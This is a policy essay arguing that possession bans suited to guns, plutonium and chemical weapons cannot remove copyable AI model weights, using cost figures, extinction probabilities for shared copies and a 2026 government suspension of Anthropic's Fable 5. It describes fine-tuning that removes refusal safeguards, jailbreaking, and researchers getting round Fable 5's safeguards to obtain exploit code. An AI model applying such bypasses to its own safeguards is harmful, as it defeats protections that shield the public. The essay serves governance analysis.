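# Why bans on possession stop working once AI model weights can be copied

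## How bans on possession work, and what model weights are

A possession offence is the crime of holding a prohibited item, whether or not the holder ever uses it for harm. Legislatures have created such offences for many items, including guns, drugs, explosives, burglary tools and forged documents. States have also agreed by treaty to give up chemical weapons, and international inspectors keep count of the plutonium and enriched uranium that a country could use to build a nuclear bomb. In each case, the authorities try to reduce a danger by controlling who holds an item, before seeing what the holder does with it.

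Some proposals for governing artificial intelligence would extend this method to AI models by controlling their weights. Weights are the numbers a trained model uses to turn inputs into outputs, and they are stored as a file. Anyone who holds the file can copy it perfectly at almost no cost. The law of possession developed around objects that can't be copied this way, such as pistols and plutonium. How much of that law would work for weights depends on what a ban on possession does and which of its effects require the item to be scarce.

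### The four jobs of a possession ban

A ban on possession has four effects. It lets the authorities find and remove the items, so that fewer exist. It also lets police arrest someone before any harm has happened, discourages people from acquiring the item, and gives prosecutors a case that is easy to prove. Lawmakers rarely separate these effects, because with an ordinary object a single seizure and conviction can achieve them all.

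The English Court of Appeal case *Rehman, R. v* (2005) shows how a ban on possession works. One of the two appellants was a 24-year-old collector of models who had bought a blank-firing replica handgun from a French website. He paid with his own credit card, gave the address he shared with his parents, and kept the gun in a box under his bed. Guns of that type are easy to convert to fire live rounds, and criminals had often used them. Police learned of the order and came with a search warrant, and he showed them where the gun was. The judge sentenced him to five years in prison, the minimum Parliament had set for possessing such a weapon. He had hurt nobody, and the prosecution did not dispute that he had every reason to think the gun was legal.

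The Court of Appeal gave two reasons why Parliament would want so harsh a minimum sentence even for a man this harmless. The first was deterrence, which means punishing the offender severely to warn everyone else, whatever his own circumstances. The second concerned the stock of guns, because a gun kept in a box may be stolen and end up with someone more dangerous than the man who bought it. The judges also recognised that the offence requires no intention to break the law, and that a severe sentence cannot deter somebody who has no idea he is doing wrong. They concluded that a court may go below five years where that term would be arbitrary and disproportionate.

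Dubber (2001), a critic of possession offences, gives the fullest account of how they allow early arrest and easy proof. *Policing Possession* argued that American possession offences had taken over the role of vagrancy laws, which police had used for centuries to remove people they thought undesirable, until courts began to strike those laws down in the 1960s. By his count, New York had at least 153 possession offences, which accounted for one in five prison or jail sentences that the state's courts imposed in 1998.

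Dubber places these offences on a line from danger to harm. Simple possession is farthest from harm, followed by possession with intent to use the item, preparation, attempt, and finally use. Oddly, the law ordinarily leaves preparation alone yet punishes the bare possession that comes before it. Lawyers call an unfinished crime such as an attempt "inchoate", and Dubber calls possession an "inchoate inchoate offense", an attempt to attempt. Punishing possession appeals to people who want to prevent harm because it lets police step in while the danger is still only a possibility. But the ban also catches holders who would never have gone any further. Dubber gives the example of a passenger who, when armed men try to steal the car, grabs a gun from under the driver's seat and shoots one of them in the leg. Self-defence clears the passenger of assault, but not of possessing the gun without a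 licence.

Possession is easy to prove. Dubber writes that the case "begins and ends with a search". For most crimes a prosecutor must prove an act and a guilty state of mind. Possession is a state, so there is no act to prove, and under some statutes the prosecutor need not show that the holder knew what he had. Control over the thing is enough, even if the holder never touched it. New York law goes further and presumes that people in a car with a gun possess the gun, and that people in a room or a car with certain drugs possess them knowingly, so the defendant must persuade the court otherwise.

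His figures for New York in 1998 largely bear this out. Police made 106,565 arrests for possession, and 33,219 of the people they arrested went to prison or jail. Only 295 cases reached a verdict from a judge or jury, and 129 of those verdicts were acquittals. Almost everyone else who was charged pleaded guilty to avoid a long sentence, so the state rarely had to prove its case. Weak cases are probably the most likely to go to trial, so the acquittal rate is a poor guide to the rest, but it does suggest that convictions were easy to get partly because of plea bargains and not just because of the evidence.

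Dubber regards this convenience as the main thing wrong with possession offences. Officers decide whom to search, the offence follows people into their homes, and the burden falls mostly on the poor and on racial minorities. The only constitutional barrier he found was a 1969 US Supreme Court ruling that protected the private possession of obscene material as a matter of free speech but left states free to punish the possession of drugs, guns and stolen goods. Supporters of gun control would say that many of the same features are why the offences work. Either way, early arrest and easy proof are powers over people. To use them, a prosecutor has to link one person to one object, however many other such objects exist.

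For stock control, only that number matters. Dubber describes a procedure for disposing of the item that is separate from punishing its holder. New York officials must destroy an illegal gun or make it useless, unless a judge or prosecutor certifies that justice requires keeping it or a police laboratory wants it for research. They can put down a dangerous dog or confine it permanently. A car that someone used to carry gambling records is not dangerous in itself, so the state may sell it or keep it for official use.

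### What stock control needs

Destroying a seized gun makes people safer only if four conditions hold. Guns must come from few sources, or new ones will arrive as fast as officials remove old ones. It must be impossible for two parties to hold the same gun at once, so that seizing it leaves the holder without it. Guns must be hard to make, or the holder will replace the one he lost. The authorities must also be able to find them. Each condition can be partly met, and strength on one can make up for weakness on another.

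Granting one person possession of a movable thing almost always means denying it to another, as the legal historians Pollock and Maitland observed. This is so obvious with physical objects that hardly anyone states it, but Dubber cites them to complain that courts ignore it when they convict everyone in a car of possessing a single pistol. Even in those cases, once the police take the pistol, nobody in the car has it any more.

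Fissile material, the uranium and plutonium that can sustain the chain reaction in a bomb, comes closest to meeting every condition. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear plants, measures it in "significant quantities". The 2022 edition of its *Safeguards Glossary* defines one as the approximate amount with which the possibility of making a nuclear explosive cannot be excluded. That is 8 kilograms of plutonium, 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium, or 75 kilograms of uranium-235 in less enriched uranium. Moore (2025), in *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"*, quotes the common understanding of the term as roughly enough for one Nagasaki-type weapon.

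Many countries have uranium ore, but there are few sources of the more refined material needed for a bomb. The IAEA's full procedures do not apply to mining or ore processing. They begin once the material is pure enough for fuel or enrichment, because making a bomb from that point requires large, specialised plants. Inside those plants, inspectors compare the operator's records with what they can weigh and count, put seals on containers, review camera footage and take environmental samples. The IAEA also lists the tricks it expects from a cheating operator, including false records, dummy fuel assemblies, and material borrowed from another facility during the inspection. An operator needs such tricks only because removing a kilogram of material leaves the plant a kilogram short.

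Inspectors also have some time to notice a loss. The agency estimates that a state that had already built and tested everything else would need 7 to 10 days to turn plutonium or highly enriched uranium metal into bomb components, one to three weeks from purified compounds, one to three months from used reactor fuel, and three to twelve months from low-enriched uranium. These estimates determine how quickly inspectors must be able to detect a loss. The agency expects the risk of early detection to deter states from trying, although it concedes that nobody can really measure the effect.

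Critics think the margins are too generous. The Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* repeats a proposal to cut the thresholds for plutonium and highly enriched uranium by a factor of about eight, which would lower the plutonium threshold to around one kilogram. If the lower figure is right, a state could divert enough for a bomb while staying below the amount inspectors aim to detect. Finding hidden material is even harder. The IAEA does not offer absolute assurance, and it overhauled its methods in the 1990s after the discovery of undeclared material and activities in some states that had accepted full inspection. Still, the dispute is over how small a missing amount should cause alarm, and both sides accept that diverted material is gone from where it was.

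Chemical weapons are the best example of stock control carried through to the end. On 7 July 2023, at a plant in Kentucky, the United States destroyed the last munition in the stockpiles declared by members of the Chemical Weapons Convention. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, the OPCW (2023), had by then verified the destruction of 72,304 tonnes since the treaty came into force in 1997. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Completes Landmark CWC Destruction*, Russia had declared roughly 40,000 tonnes and the United States nearly 30,000. The work took 26 years even though these two governments owned almost all of the declared stock and both let inspectors watch.

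Only declared stocks were covered. Egypt, Israel, North Korea and South Sudan remained outside the convention, and the Arms Control Association notes that the OPCW and many countries have accused Russia and Syria of keeping secret stocks and using them. Destroying shells also doesn't remove the knowledge of how to fill new ones. When the destruction of the declared stocks was complete, the OPCW's director-general, Fernando Arias, said that preventing re-emergence remained a priority. Chemical weapons are easier to make again than nuclear ones, so the inspectors' work continues after the stock reaches zero.

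Firearms meet the conditions less well, as Australia's experience shows. After a gunman killed 35 people at Port Arthur in 1996, the government bought back guns and tightened the law. The Department of Home Affairs' *Record number of firearms in Australia show need for gun reform laws* reports that thirty years later Australians owned 4,113,735 firearms, more than at the time of the massacre. The population has also grown much larger, so the number per head may well have fallen. But factories and importers kept supplying new guns to people with licences, so the stock could grow again after the government had reduced it.

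The terrorist attack at Bondi Beach in December 2025 led to another round of gun restrictions. New South Wales limited how many guns one person may own, reclassified some types and cut licence periods from five years to two, according to the Prime Minister of Australia's *NSW first to get national gun buyback underway*. The new limits affect up to 274,000 registered firearms, about 24 per cent of the state's total, according to an estimate in The Nightly's *NSW government reaches deal on gun buyback scheme with Federal Government*. The government can make such an estimate because owners have to register their guns. A ban also needs a way to find the banned item, and registration largely provides one, at least for legal guns.

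Xinhua's *Almost 2,000 guns surrendered in 1st month of buyback scheme* (2026) reports that owners handed in 1,949 firearms in November 2026 and applied to hand in 8,946 more. Together these are about 4 per cent of the 274,000, although one month is too short to judge a scheme. In Western Australia, which started earlier, owners and dealers surrendered 83,764 firearms between February 2024 and January 2026, and gun ownership fell by 24 per cent in two years, according to the Government of Western Australia's *Buyback ends with more than 83,000 firearms surrendered*. So a government can shrink a stock of hundreds of thousands of objects held by many private owners if it knows who has them and is willing to pay. It cannot easily keep the stock small while the supply continues. A national scheme also depends on state and territory governments, and only New South Wales and the Australian Capital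 Territory, of Australia's eight states and territories, had joined by December 2026.

Disease agents fall between guns and files because they multiply. Someone with one vial of a bacterium can grow a second, so police who seize one vial may leave others behind, and they cannot tell from it how many there are. Bans on possession can still work because this kind of copying takes effort. The holder needs a living culture, the right nutrients and temperature, equipment, and the skill to keep the culture alive and free of contamination, and untended cultures tend to die. Controlling stocks largely worked for smallpox. After the disease was eradicated, laboratories around the world destroyed their samples or gave them up, until only one in the United States and one in Russia officially held the virus. In 2014, however, government scientists clearing out a storage room near Washington found forgotten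 vials of it.

### What model weights are

A model such as the ones behind chatbots consists mostly of a very long list of numbers, called weights. The US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), which studied the public release of such models under a 2023 executive order, describes weights as the numerical values a model has learned in training. Training means showing the model a vast number of examples and adjusting the weights a little at a time until its outputs come closer to what the developer wants, so no engineer chooses the individual values. For a language model, the examples are text, cut into trillions of fragments called tokens.

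Running a trained model to get outputs from it is called inference. The computer turns the user's text into numbers and passes them through a series of layers. In its simplest form, a layer computes *y* = *f*(*Wx* + *b*), where *x* is the list of numbers coming in, *W* and *b* are weights, *f* is a fixed, simple function, and *y* goes on to the next layer. The final layer produces a score for every token that could come next. The computer uses these scores to pick a token, adds it to the text and repeats the process. Inference leaves the weights unchanged, so a model does not wear out with use or get used up like ammunition. Using the weights file also requires software that describes how the layers fit together and a computer powerful enough to do the arithmetic.

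With a closed model, the developer keeps the weights and lets others use them only through a service. Users type into a web page, or connect their own software through an application programming interface (API), and get back the outputs. The developer can watch for misuse, refuse a request, close an account or withdraw the model. With an open-weight model, anyone may download the weights and run them. Users do inference on their own machines or on rented ones. This is valuable to a hospital or a bank that does not want to send its data to anybody, but it also means that the developer no longer sees how the model is used. NTIA observes that developers who release weights cannot rescind access to them.

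Some release policies fall between open and closed. A developer can give the weights only to vetted researchers, release a model in stages and check for problems at each one, or publish the weights under a licence that forbids certain uses, though such licences are hard to enforce. A closed model's weights are also a file, so the model stays closed only as long as the developer controls every copy.

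Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model, which changes its behaviour at a small part of the original cost. Someone who has the weights can train the model on new examples and save the result. NTIA mentions users who add a language or cultural context missing from the original data. Fine-tuning can also remove safeguards, such as a model's trained habit of refusing to help with dangerous requests, and whoever does this can pass the altered version on. Users can talk some closed models out of their refusals with cleverly worded requests, which is called jailbreaking, and some developers offer fine-tuning through an API, but in both cases the developer still controls the service and can respond.

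Fine-tuning also makes it harder to define the banned item, because each fine-tuned version is a new file. Storing a model's numbers less precisely to save space, or merging two models, creates a new file too. English law can identify some prohibited handguns by a barrel shorter than 30 centimetres or an overall length under 60 centimetres, but weights have no physical dimensions to identify them by.

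Suppose the police had found a laptop under the collector's bed with the weights of a prohibited model on it. They could seize and destroy the laptop, but that might not reduce the danger if thousands of other people had downloaded the same file. Arresting this man might well prevent him from doing harm, but somebody else with a copy could still do it. The threat of five years in prison might deter a buyer who has to give a shop his name and address, but it is less clear whether it would deter someone who only has to click on a link. The prosecutor would also need to prove that a file which its holder can rename, encrypt or retrain is still the thing that the law forbids.

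## What a copy costs, and why seizure then fails

Seizing the collector's laptop might even increase the number of copies, because police laboratories usually duplicate a disk to preserve the evidence.

Economists call a good rival if one person's use of it leaves less for everyone else. Bread, pistols and plutonium are all rival. A recipe is non-rival, because any number of cooks can follow it at once. Thomas Jefferson made this point about ideas in an 1813 letter, where he compared them to a candle that lights a second candle without getting dimmer. Paul Romer built a theory of economic growth on it in *Endogenous Technological Change* (1990), which treats a design as a set of instructions. Working out the instructions is expensive, but a firm pays for that only once and can then follow them in as many factories as it likes.

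Romer distinguished non-rivalry from excludability, the owner's power to stop other people from using a good. Weights are non-rival as soon as training ends. Keeping a model closed makes it excludable, but its weights are still non-rival, so a stolen model is as easy to copy as a published one.

Economists have mostly worried that too few people will make non-rival goods. Competitors can copy a work and sell it for almost nothing, so its creator may never earn back the cost of making it. Copyright and patents address this by letting the creator sue. They can work tolerably well even when many people copy illegally, because the creator only needs enough paying customers. A government that wants to eliminate a dangerous model has a harder task, because someone can use a single surviving copy to replace all the ones the government destroys.

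### The price of another copy

Copying is cheap even when the file is enormous, as it is for Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Moonshot launched K3 on 16 July 2026 and published its weights on 27 July. At the time, K3 scored about three points below the strongest closed model on an index kept by the firm Artificial Analysis, according to ComplexDiscovery's *Open weights, open questions*. US officials were already threatening sanctions.

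Moonshot AI's K3 model has 2.8 trillion parameters, or weights, according to its documentation, *Kimi K3*. Moonshot trained it to work with weights of only four bits, or half a byte, each. At exactly that size, the weights would fill 1.4 terabytes (trillion bytes). The published files come to 1.56 terabytes, probably because the format adds scaling factors and some parts of the model need more precision. Moonshot split the weights into 96 pieces, most of them about 17 gigabytes, so a broken connection need not ruin the whole download. The weights lose no quality however many times they are copied, and software can confirm that each piece is exact by checking it against a short digital fingerprint.

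The 1.56 terabytes, or about 12.5 trillion bits, would take about 35 hours to transfer over a home connection of 100 megabits a second. At one gigabit a second, which many offices and some homes have, the transfer takes about 3.5 hours. At ten gigabits a second, an ordinary speed inside a data centre, it takes 21 minutes. These times assume that the connection runs at full speed throughout, which it rarely does. K3 is about as large as published models get. An 8-billion-parameter model at the same precision would take up roughly 4.5 gigabytes and transfer in 36 seconds at one gigabit a second.

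In October 2026, a two-terabyte portable hard drive, which is large enough for K3, cost $132 on Amazon, according to Vincent (2026), in *WD Goes All-In on Its 2TB Portable External Hard Drive*. A few weeks later, a faster two-terabyte solid-state drive, which has no moving parts, cost $300, as Vincent (2026) reported in *SanDisk's 2TB Portable SSD Doesn't Need Black Friday to Get Cheaper*. It can read data at up to 1,000 megabytes a second, so its owner could copy K3 to someone else's disk in under half an hour without using the internet, if the other disk can keep up. A bargain hunter, Sarpanch_chd (2026), in *20TB Seagate Expansion Desktop Hard Drive*, found a 20-terabyte drive for $449.99, which has room for twelve copies at about $37 each. These are sale prices, but storage was fairly expensive at the time. Solid-state drives still cost more than they had before the AI boom, according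 to Hunt (2026), in *I'm sharing these 8 Black Friday SSD deals with my gaming Discord*.

The first copy of a leading model costs vastly more than later ones. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the resources going into AI, estimates the cost of a training run by spreading the price of the chips over their working life and adding the cost of electricity. On this measure, the cost of the most expensive runs grew 2.4-fold a year from 2016. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (2024), the paper behind the estimate, puts the rate between 2.0 and 3.1. Epoch AI estimates that the main stage of training for GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in 2025, cost around $200 million. A chart by Dror Poleg, based on Epoch's data up to July 2026, shows the most expensive known run in the hundreds of millions of dollars, about ten times the figure for GPT-4 in 2023. The data cover only some models,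 and the estimates are rough.

Someone who copies a finished model avoids all the costs of developing it, most of which these figures leave out. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, and that only about a tenth of this went on final training runs. Most of the rest went on experiments, basic research and generating training data. Staff accounted for between 29 and 49 per cent of the cost of developing models such as GPT-4 and Google's Gemini Ultra. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts Anthropic's spending on computing and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, although that includes the cost of serving its customers.

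Moonshot may well spend less than its American competitors. Press reports put the cost of training Kimi K2 Thinking, an earlier and smaller model, at $4.6 million. Moonshot's chief executive, Yang Zhilin, said that this was not an official number and that the true cost was hard to work out because so much of it was research and experiments (Lv 2025, *Moonshot AI's CEO Says Reported USD4.6 Million Cost of Training Kimi K2*). By either company's figure, training costs far more than a $132 disk. The $200 million for GPT-4.5 would buy about 1.5 million disks, and $4.6 million would buy about 35,000.

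If the original costs *F* to make and each copy costs *c*, then *N* copies cost *F* + *cN* in total, or *F*/*N* + *c* each. With *F* at $200 million and *c* at $132, ten copies cost about $20 million each, while a million copies cost $332 each. The cost per kilogram of plutonium doesn't fall this way, because the second kilogram takes about as much reactor fuel and chemical processing as the first.

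Weights meet one condition of stock control very well, because few organisations can make a leading model from scratch. In 2024 Epoch expected the largest training runs to cost more than $1 billion by 2027, which would exclude all but the best-funded organisations. Weights fail another condition because the expense of training doesn't limit the number of suppliers. Anyone a maker gives the file to can become a supplier for the price of a disk, and the police spend far more on getting a warrant and searching a house than the holder spends on replacing what they take.

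K3 had spread beyond its developer, Moonshot, on the day of its release. Hugging Face, the main website for sharing AI models, hosts a complete copy under another user's name, last updated on 27 July. That same day, seven companies were selling access to K3 through the marketplace OpenRouter, according to *moonshotai/Kimi-K3* (Willison, 2026). Some may have received the weights early as Moonshot's partners.

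This was all legal. The licence that Moonshot AI attached to K3 lets anyone copy, alter, publish, distribute and sell the weights. Large companies that sell access to the model need a separate agreement with Moonshot, and very successful products must display its name. Nobody has to register a copy, report passing one on, or delete it if Moonshot changes its mind. The authorities therefore have no list of holders like the gun register in New South Wales.

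### Removing every copy

Suppose that *N* copies exist, and that the authorities find and destroy each one with probability *s*. If the searches are independent, the chance of destroying all the copies is *s*ᴺ. Even if *s* is 0.99, that chance is 90 per cent for 10 copies, 37 per cent for 100, and about one in 23,000 for 1,000.

Searching harder helps only to a limited extent. To have an even chance of finding all 1,000 copies, the authorities must have no more than about a seven in 10,000 chance of missing each one. For 10,000 copies, the limit falls to about seven in 100,000. In general, the highest tolerable miss rate is about 0.69 divided by *N*, the number of copies, so a tenfold increase in copies requires a search that is ten times less likely to miss each one.

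A search that found 99 per cent of 1,000 illegal guns would leave about ten in circulation, and the other 990 would be gone unless somebody made or imported replacements. Each gun that officials destroy reduces the danger a little, so a buyback can be worthwhile even if it reaches only a quarter of the stock. An equally successful search for 1,000 copies of K3 would also leave about ten. But if every holder made one copy for somebody new in each round, seven rounds would bring the total to 1,280, which would take about a day at one gigabit a second. A thousand people would have to want the file, but the disks would cost only about $38,000 at the price of the 20-terabyte drive.

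### Copies of copies

The calculation so far assumes a fixed number of copies, but people keep sharing them while the police search. NTIA gives the example of Mixtral 8x7B, which the French company Mistral AI released through BitTorrent, a file-sharing system designed so that no one party controls it. BitTorrent cuts a file into pieces, and each person downloading it also sends the pieces they already have to others. New recipients therefore add to the supply, and the release doesn't depend on a central server that a court could order shut down.

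Mathematicians model this kind of growth and removal with a linear birth-death process, which they also use for animal populations and the early stages of epidemics. Each copy produces new copies at an average rate of *a* a day, and the authorities destroy each copy at a rate of *b* a day. "Linear" means that twice as many copies produce twice as many new ones. If there are *n* copies at the start, the average number after *t* days is *n* times *e* to the power (*a* − *b*)*t*, where *e* is about 2.718. If *a* is larger than *b*, this average grows without limit. Even then, while there are few copies, the authorities may by chance destroy them all before anyone shares them.

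The chance of this follows from a short argument. Let *q* be the probability that a single copy and all its descendants eventually die out. The first thing to happen to the copy is either that the authorities destroy it, with probability *b*/(*a* + *b*), or that somebody copies it, with probability *a*/(*a* + *b*). After copying there are two copies, and both lines must die out, which has probability *q*². So

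*q* = *b*/(*a* + *b*) + *q*² × *a*/(*a* + *b*).

This equation has two solutions, *q* = 1 and *q* = *b*/*a*, and the probability of dying out is the smaller one. If copying is faster than seizure, the line descended from a single copy dies out with probability *b*/*a*, and *n* separate lines all die out with probability (*b*/*a*)ⁿ. If copying is no faster than seizure, all the lines are certain to die out.

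Suppose, for illustration, that each copy is duplicated at a rate of one a day and seized at a rate of 0.5 a day, so it survives for two days on average. If there is one copy at the start, the authorities have a 50 per cent chance of eventually seizing it and every copy made from it. With ten copies at the start, the chance of eventually seizing them all is one in 1,024, and with twenty it is about one in a million.

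It would be much better, then, to push *a* below *b*, by making people reluctant to share or by finding copies faster. If the two rates were reversed, so that *a* was 0.5 and *b* was 1, the authorities would have an even chance of eliminating 1,000 copies within about 13 days. If both rates were exactly one a day, 1,000 copies would still be sure to die out eventually, but there would be only an even chance of that happening within about four years, and people could use the model in the meantime.

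Delay matters because copying can start before seizure does. Suppose one copy leaks and the authorities need *T* days to notice it, obtain a court order and organise a search. During that time, copies multiply at rate *a* and nobody removes any. The probability that there is still only one copy when seizure starts is *p* = *e* to the power −*aT*. Averaging over the possible numbers of copies at that point gives a chance of extinction of *pq*/(1 − (1 − *p*)*q*). With the same illustrative rates as before, one a day for copying and 0.5 for seizure, the results are as follows.

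| Days before seizure starts | Average number of copies by then | Chance that all copies die out |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 50% |
| 1 | 2.7 | 27% |
| 2 | 7.4 | 12% |
| 3 | 20 | 4.7% |
| 5 | 148 | 0.7% |
| 10 | 22,000 | 0.005% |

After the first few days, each further day of delay divides the chance of success by about 2.7. Most of the remaining chance comes from cases where, by luck, few copies have been made. If there were always exactly 148 copies after five days, the probability of eliminating them all would be practically zero. About half of the 0.7 per cent chance of success at five days comes from the rare cases in which nobody has made a copy.

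A stronger effort doesn't make up for a late start. If the authorities nearly doubled their seizure rate to 0.9 a day, they would have a 90 per cent chance of eliminating a single copy by starting at once, but less than a 6 per cent chance if they started after five days. They would have twice that chance at the original rate if they started after two days.

The rates in the table are illustrative, not forecasts for K3 or any other model, but one copy a day is feasible. Sending K3 once a day takes a steady upload speed of about 144 megabits a second, which is easy for a company and possible for some homes. At 20 megabits a second, sending one copy would take a week, though the holder could mail a disk instead. A popular public release would spread much faster than the table suggests, while a stolen file that the thief wants to keep for himself might hardly spread at all.

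Real rates would also change over time. People probably copy a new model fastest in its first days, when it is in the news and the authorities have hardly begun. Copying slows once most people who want the file have it, and the number of copies cannot grow for ever as it does in the equations. *a* could therefore eventually fall below *b*, which would give the authorities a second chance, but *b* is likely to fall as well, because by then they will have removed the copies that were easy to find.

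### How real copies differ

Real searches are rarely independent. Many copies of a model may be held by the same few hosting companies, and one order to a host can remove all the copies on its servers. If five companies held all 1,000 copies, and an order to each worked with probability 0.99, the authorities would remove every copy 95 per cent of the time instead of 0.004 per cent. NTIA expects takedown requests to depend on this concentration, since large and heavily used models are more likely to run in commercial data centres. K3 is partly concentrated in this way, since the original, the duplicate under another user's name and a listing for Dell customers are all on Hugging Face.

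Having most copies on big hosts stops helping the police once enough private copies exist elsewhere. If ten people had also saved the file at home, and the police had an even chance of finding each of those copies, the 95 per cent chance of finding every copy would fall to about 0.1 per cent. Relying on shared hosts can also hinder the police, because if a government refuses to cooperate, every copy in its data centres survives, however good the search is elsewhere.

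Most holders of an open-weight model are probably law-abiding, and many would delete it if the law required them to. Companies have lawyers and care about their reputations, so they would also stop sharing the file. This cooperation can help far more than extra searching. Suppose 950 of 1,000 holders delete their copies on request. The police then have only 50 to find, and with an *s* of 0.99 they would seize them all 61 per cent of the time.

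The 50 who ignore the request are likely to be the hardest to find. If *s* is 0.9 for them, the chance of success falls to about half a per cent. The simple formula overestimates the chance of complete removal whenever some copies are harder to find than others. If 100 copies are equally easy to find, with an *s* of 0.95, the chance of removing them all is 0.6 per cent. If the authorities are certain to find 90 of them and have a 50 per cent chance of finding each of the other ten, the average *s* is still 0.95, but the chance of finding them all is only 0.1 per cent.

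Inspectors would also struggle to confirm that cooperative holders had deleted the weights as promised. They cannot weigh what is left, as they can with plutonium. A company can wipe a disk in front of witnesses and still have the file in last month's backup, perhaps without knowing it.

Some copies will never turn up. A disk in a drawer gives off no signal, and its owner can encrypt the contents so that even officers who seize it cannot read them. If each of 100 holders independently has a 1 per cent chance of hiding a copy beyond reach, the chance that at least one does so is 63 per cent. In the birth-death process, a copy that nobody can find has a seizure rate of zero, so extinction is impossible as long as its owner keeps it. The authorities could seize every visible copy, and the file could still reappear a year later. Disks wear out, but a careful owner can move the file to a new one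 in an afternoon. The smallpox vials found near Washington in 2014 had also gone unnoticed, but unlike a file, they could not have spread around the world over the internet.

One reply is that a copy nobody can find does little harm. GitHub, a website where programmers share code, told NTIA that even material posted publicly on the internet is obscure by default and becomes widely available only when platforms and users draw attention to it. To reach many people, a holder has to advertise the file, which also helps the police find it. The equations ignore this link between copying and seizure. Authorities who remove every copy they find might never eliminate a model, but they could keep it away from people who would use it only if it were easy to get.

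How much it helps to make a model hard to find depends on the kind of harm. If the danger comes from thousands of casual users, such as people who make fake nude images of their classmates, it could prevent most of the harm. It offers little protection against one skilled group that wants to use the model to help build a weapon, because such a group may have saved a copy on the first day and has no reason to advertise it. The group would still need computers powerful enough to run the model, which are harder to hide than a disk.

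## Control while only a few copies exist

As long as one company holds every copy of a model and obeys the law, the authorities can put the model out of everyone's reach with a single order. This happened in June 2026, when a letter from the US Commerce Department led Anthropic, a leading American AI developer, to withdraw its two most powerful models worldwide within hours.

### The June 2026 suspension

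Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both run on the same underlying model, but Fable 5 has strong safeguards against misuse for hacking, and anyone could use it. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small number of partners who look for software weaknesses to fix.

At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes an order to cut off every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including the company's own foreign employees. Lutnick required a government licence for any access by foreign nationals and threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). He did not explain why the restrictions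 were necessary. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so late that evening it shut off both models covered by the order for everyone, including Americans. Its older models stayed available.

On 26 June the government let a set of American organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the order on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). In return, Anthropic agreed to look for and fix security risks, work with the government on procedures for these and future models, and report malicious activity. Sobhan (2026) reported in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* that Lutnick kept the right to reimpose the restrictions.

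The government had acted after learning that researchers at Amazon had found a way round Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one of them. David Sacks, formerly the White House's adviser on AI, said that the technique could make a cyber weapon work and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. But Anthropic called the finding narrow and minor. The company tested other models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, and found that many weaker ones could identify the same vulnerabilities and that every model it tried could write the same code.

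Anthropic ran these tests itself and had an obvious interest in the result. If the results are right, though, the order removed very little marginal risk, which is the danger a release adds beyond what people can already do with existing tools. Jeffrey Kessler, head of the Commerce Department's export control bureau, told Congress in July that the decision rested on the government's evaluation of the risks of spreading the model. He said such assessments were the job of another Commerce body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (S&P Global, 2026). According to Anthropic, researchers there tested Fable 5's old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong.

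### Whether using a model counts as an export

Export control law governs what American companies may send abroad. Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, a private notice to one company that it now needs a licence for a particular export. Such a letter takes effect at once. The department has often sent them to chip makers about particular Chinese customers. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* calls this letter's breadth unprecedented.

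The powers Lutnick cited fit the order poorly, according to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* One is a regulation about military intelligence users in certain countries, including Russia, China and Venezuela, but the order covered foreigners of every nationality. The other is a statute that allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security.

It is also unclear whether Anthropic exports anything when a foreigner uses its model. If a company releases controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States, the law treats this as an export to that person's home country. But someone who uses Fable 5 sends a prompt and gets an answer, and never sees the weights. The export control bureau has treated cloud computing as a service outside its rules, and in 2016 it said that potential access to technology alone is not a release. The government could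 reply that a foreign company can train its own model on the answers (distillation). Harvard Law Review doubts that this argument would succeed. The rule on releases to foreigners expressly leaves out finished programs, even though engineers can sometimes work backwards from them to the source code.

Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, was more sympathetic to the government and thought its legal theory at least plausible. The regulations define technology as information necessary to develop or use a controlled item, and some of a model's answers might qualify. But he pointed out that in January the House of Representatives had passed a bill to extend export law to remote access, presumably because its members thought existing law did not cover it.

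Both analyses treat the weights as the clearest case, since giving a foreign employee the file would probably count as a release. The law is therefore firmest about the file, which Anthropic's customers never had. The order mainly cut off access, where the law is weakest.

On 18 June, four members of the House, two from each party, asked Lutnick in their *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026) whether he had followed the consultation and public notice steps in the statute, and whether unrestricted models, including open-weight ones, had the same abilities. Kessler later said that other departments had not reviewed the letter and that the law did not require them to. The company Legion Legaltech sued on 23 June, but Lutnick lifted the order a week later, so the courts may never settle the question.

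### Why the shutdown worked

Anthropic could obey because it had kept control of the weights. Its customers reach Fable 5 through an API, so the weights never leave the company's servers, as Rozenshtein explains. To shut the model off, Anthropic only had to stop answering requests. It didn't need to find its customers or search anything they owned.

The order also didn't require anyone to destroy the weights, so service could resume a day after the government reversed its decision. If the order was a mistake, as Anthropic maintains, the company and its customers lost the use of a product for less than three weeks. An order to delete the weights would have been far harder to undo, and an order to recall a published model could not have worked this way.

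Control of the service also allowed Anthropic to change it. During the suspension, the company trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests and answers for danger. Anthropic reports that it blocks Amazon's technique in more than 99 per cent of cases but also stops more harmless coding requests. When Fable 5 came back, every user got the new classifier at once. A developer can't make this kind of update to weights on someone else's disk. A thief who took Fable 5's weights would not have the classifiers, and would probably have something close to Mythos 5 because the two products share an underlying model.

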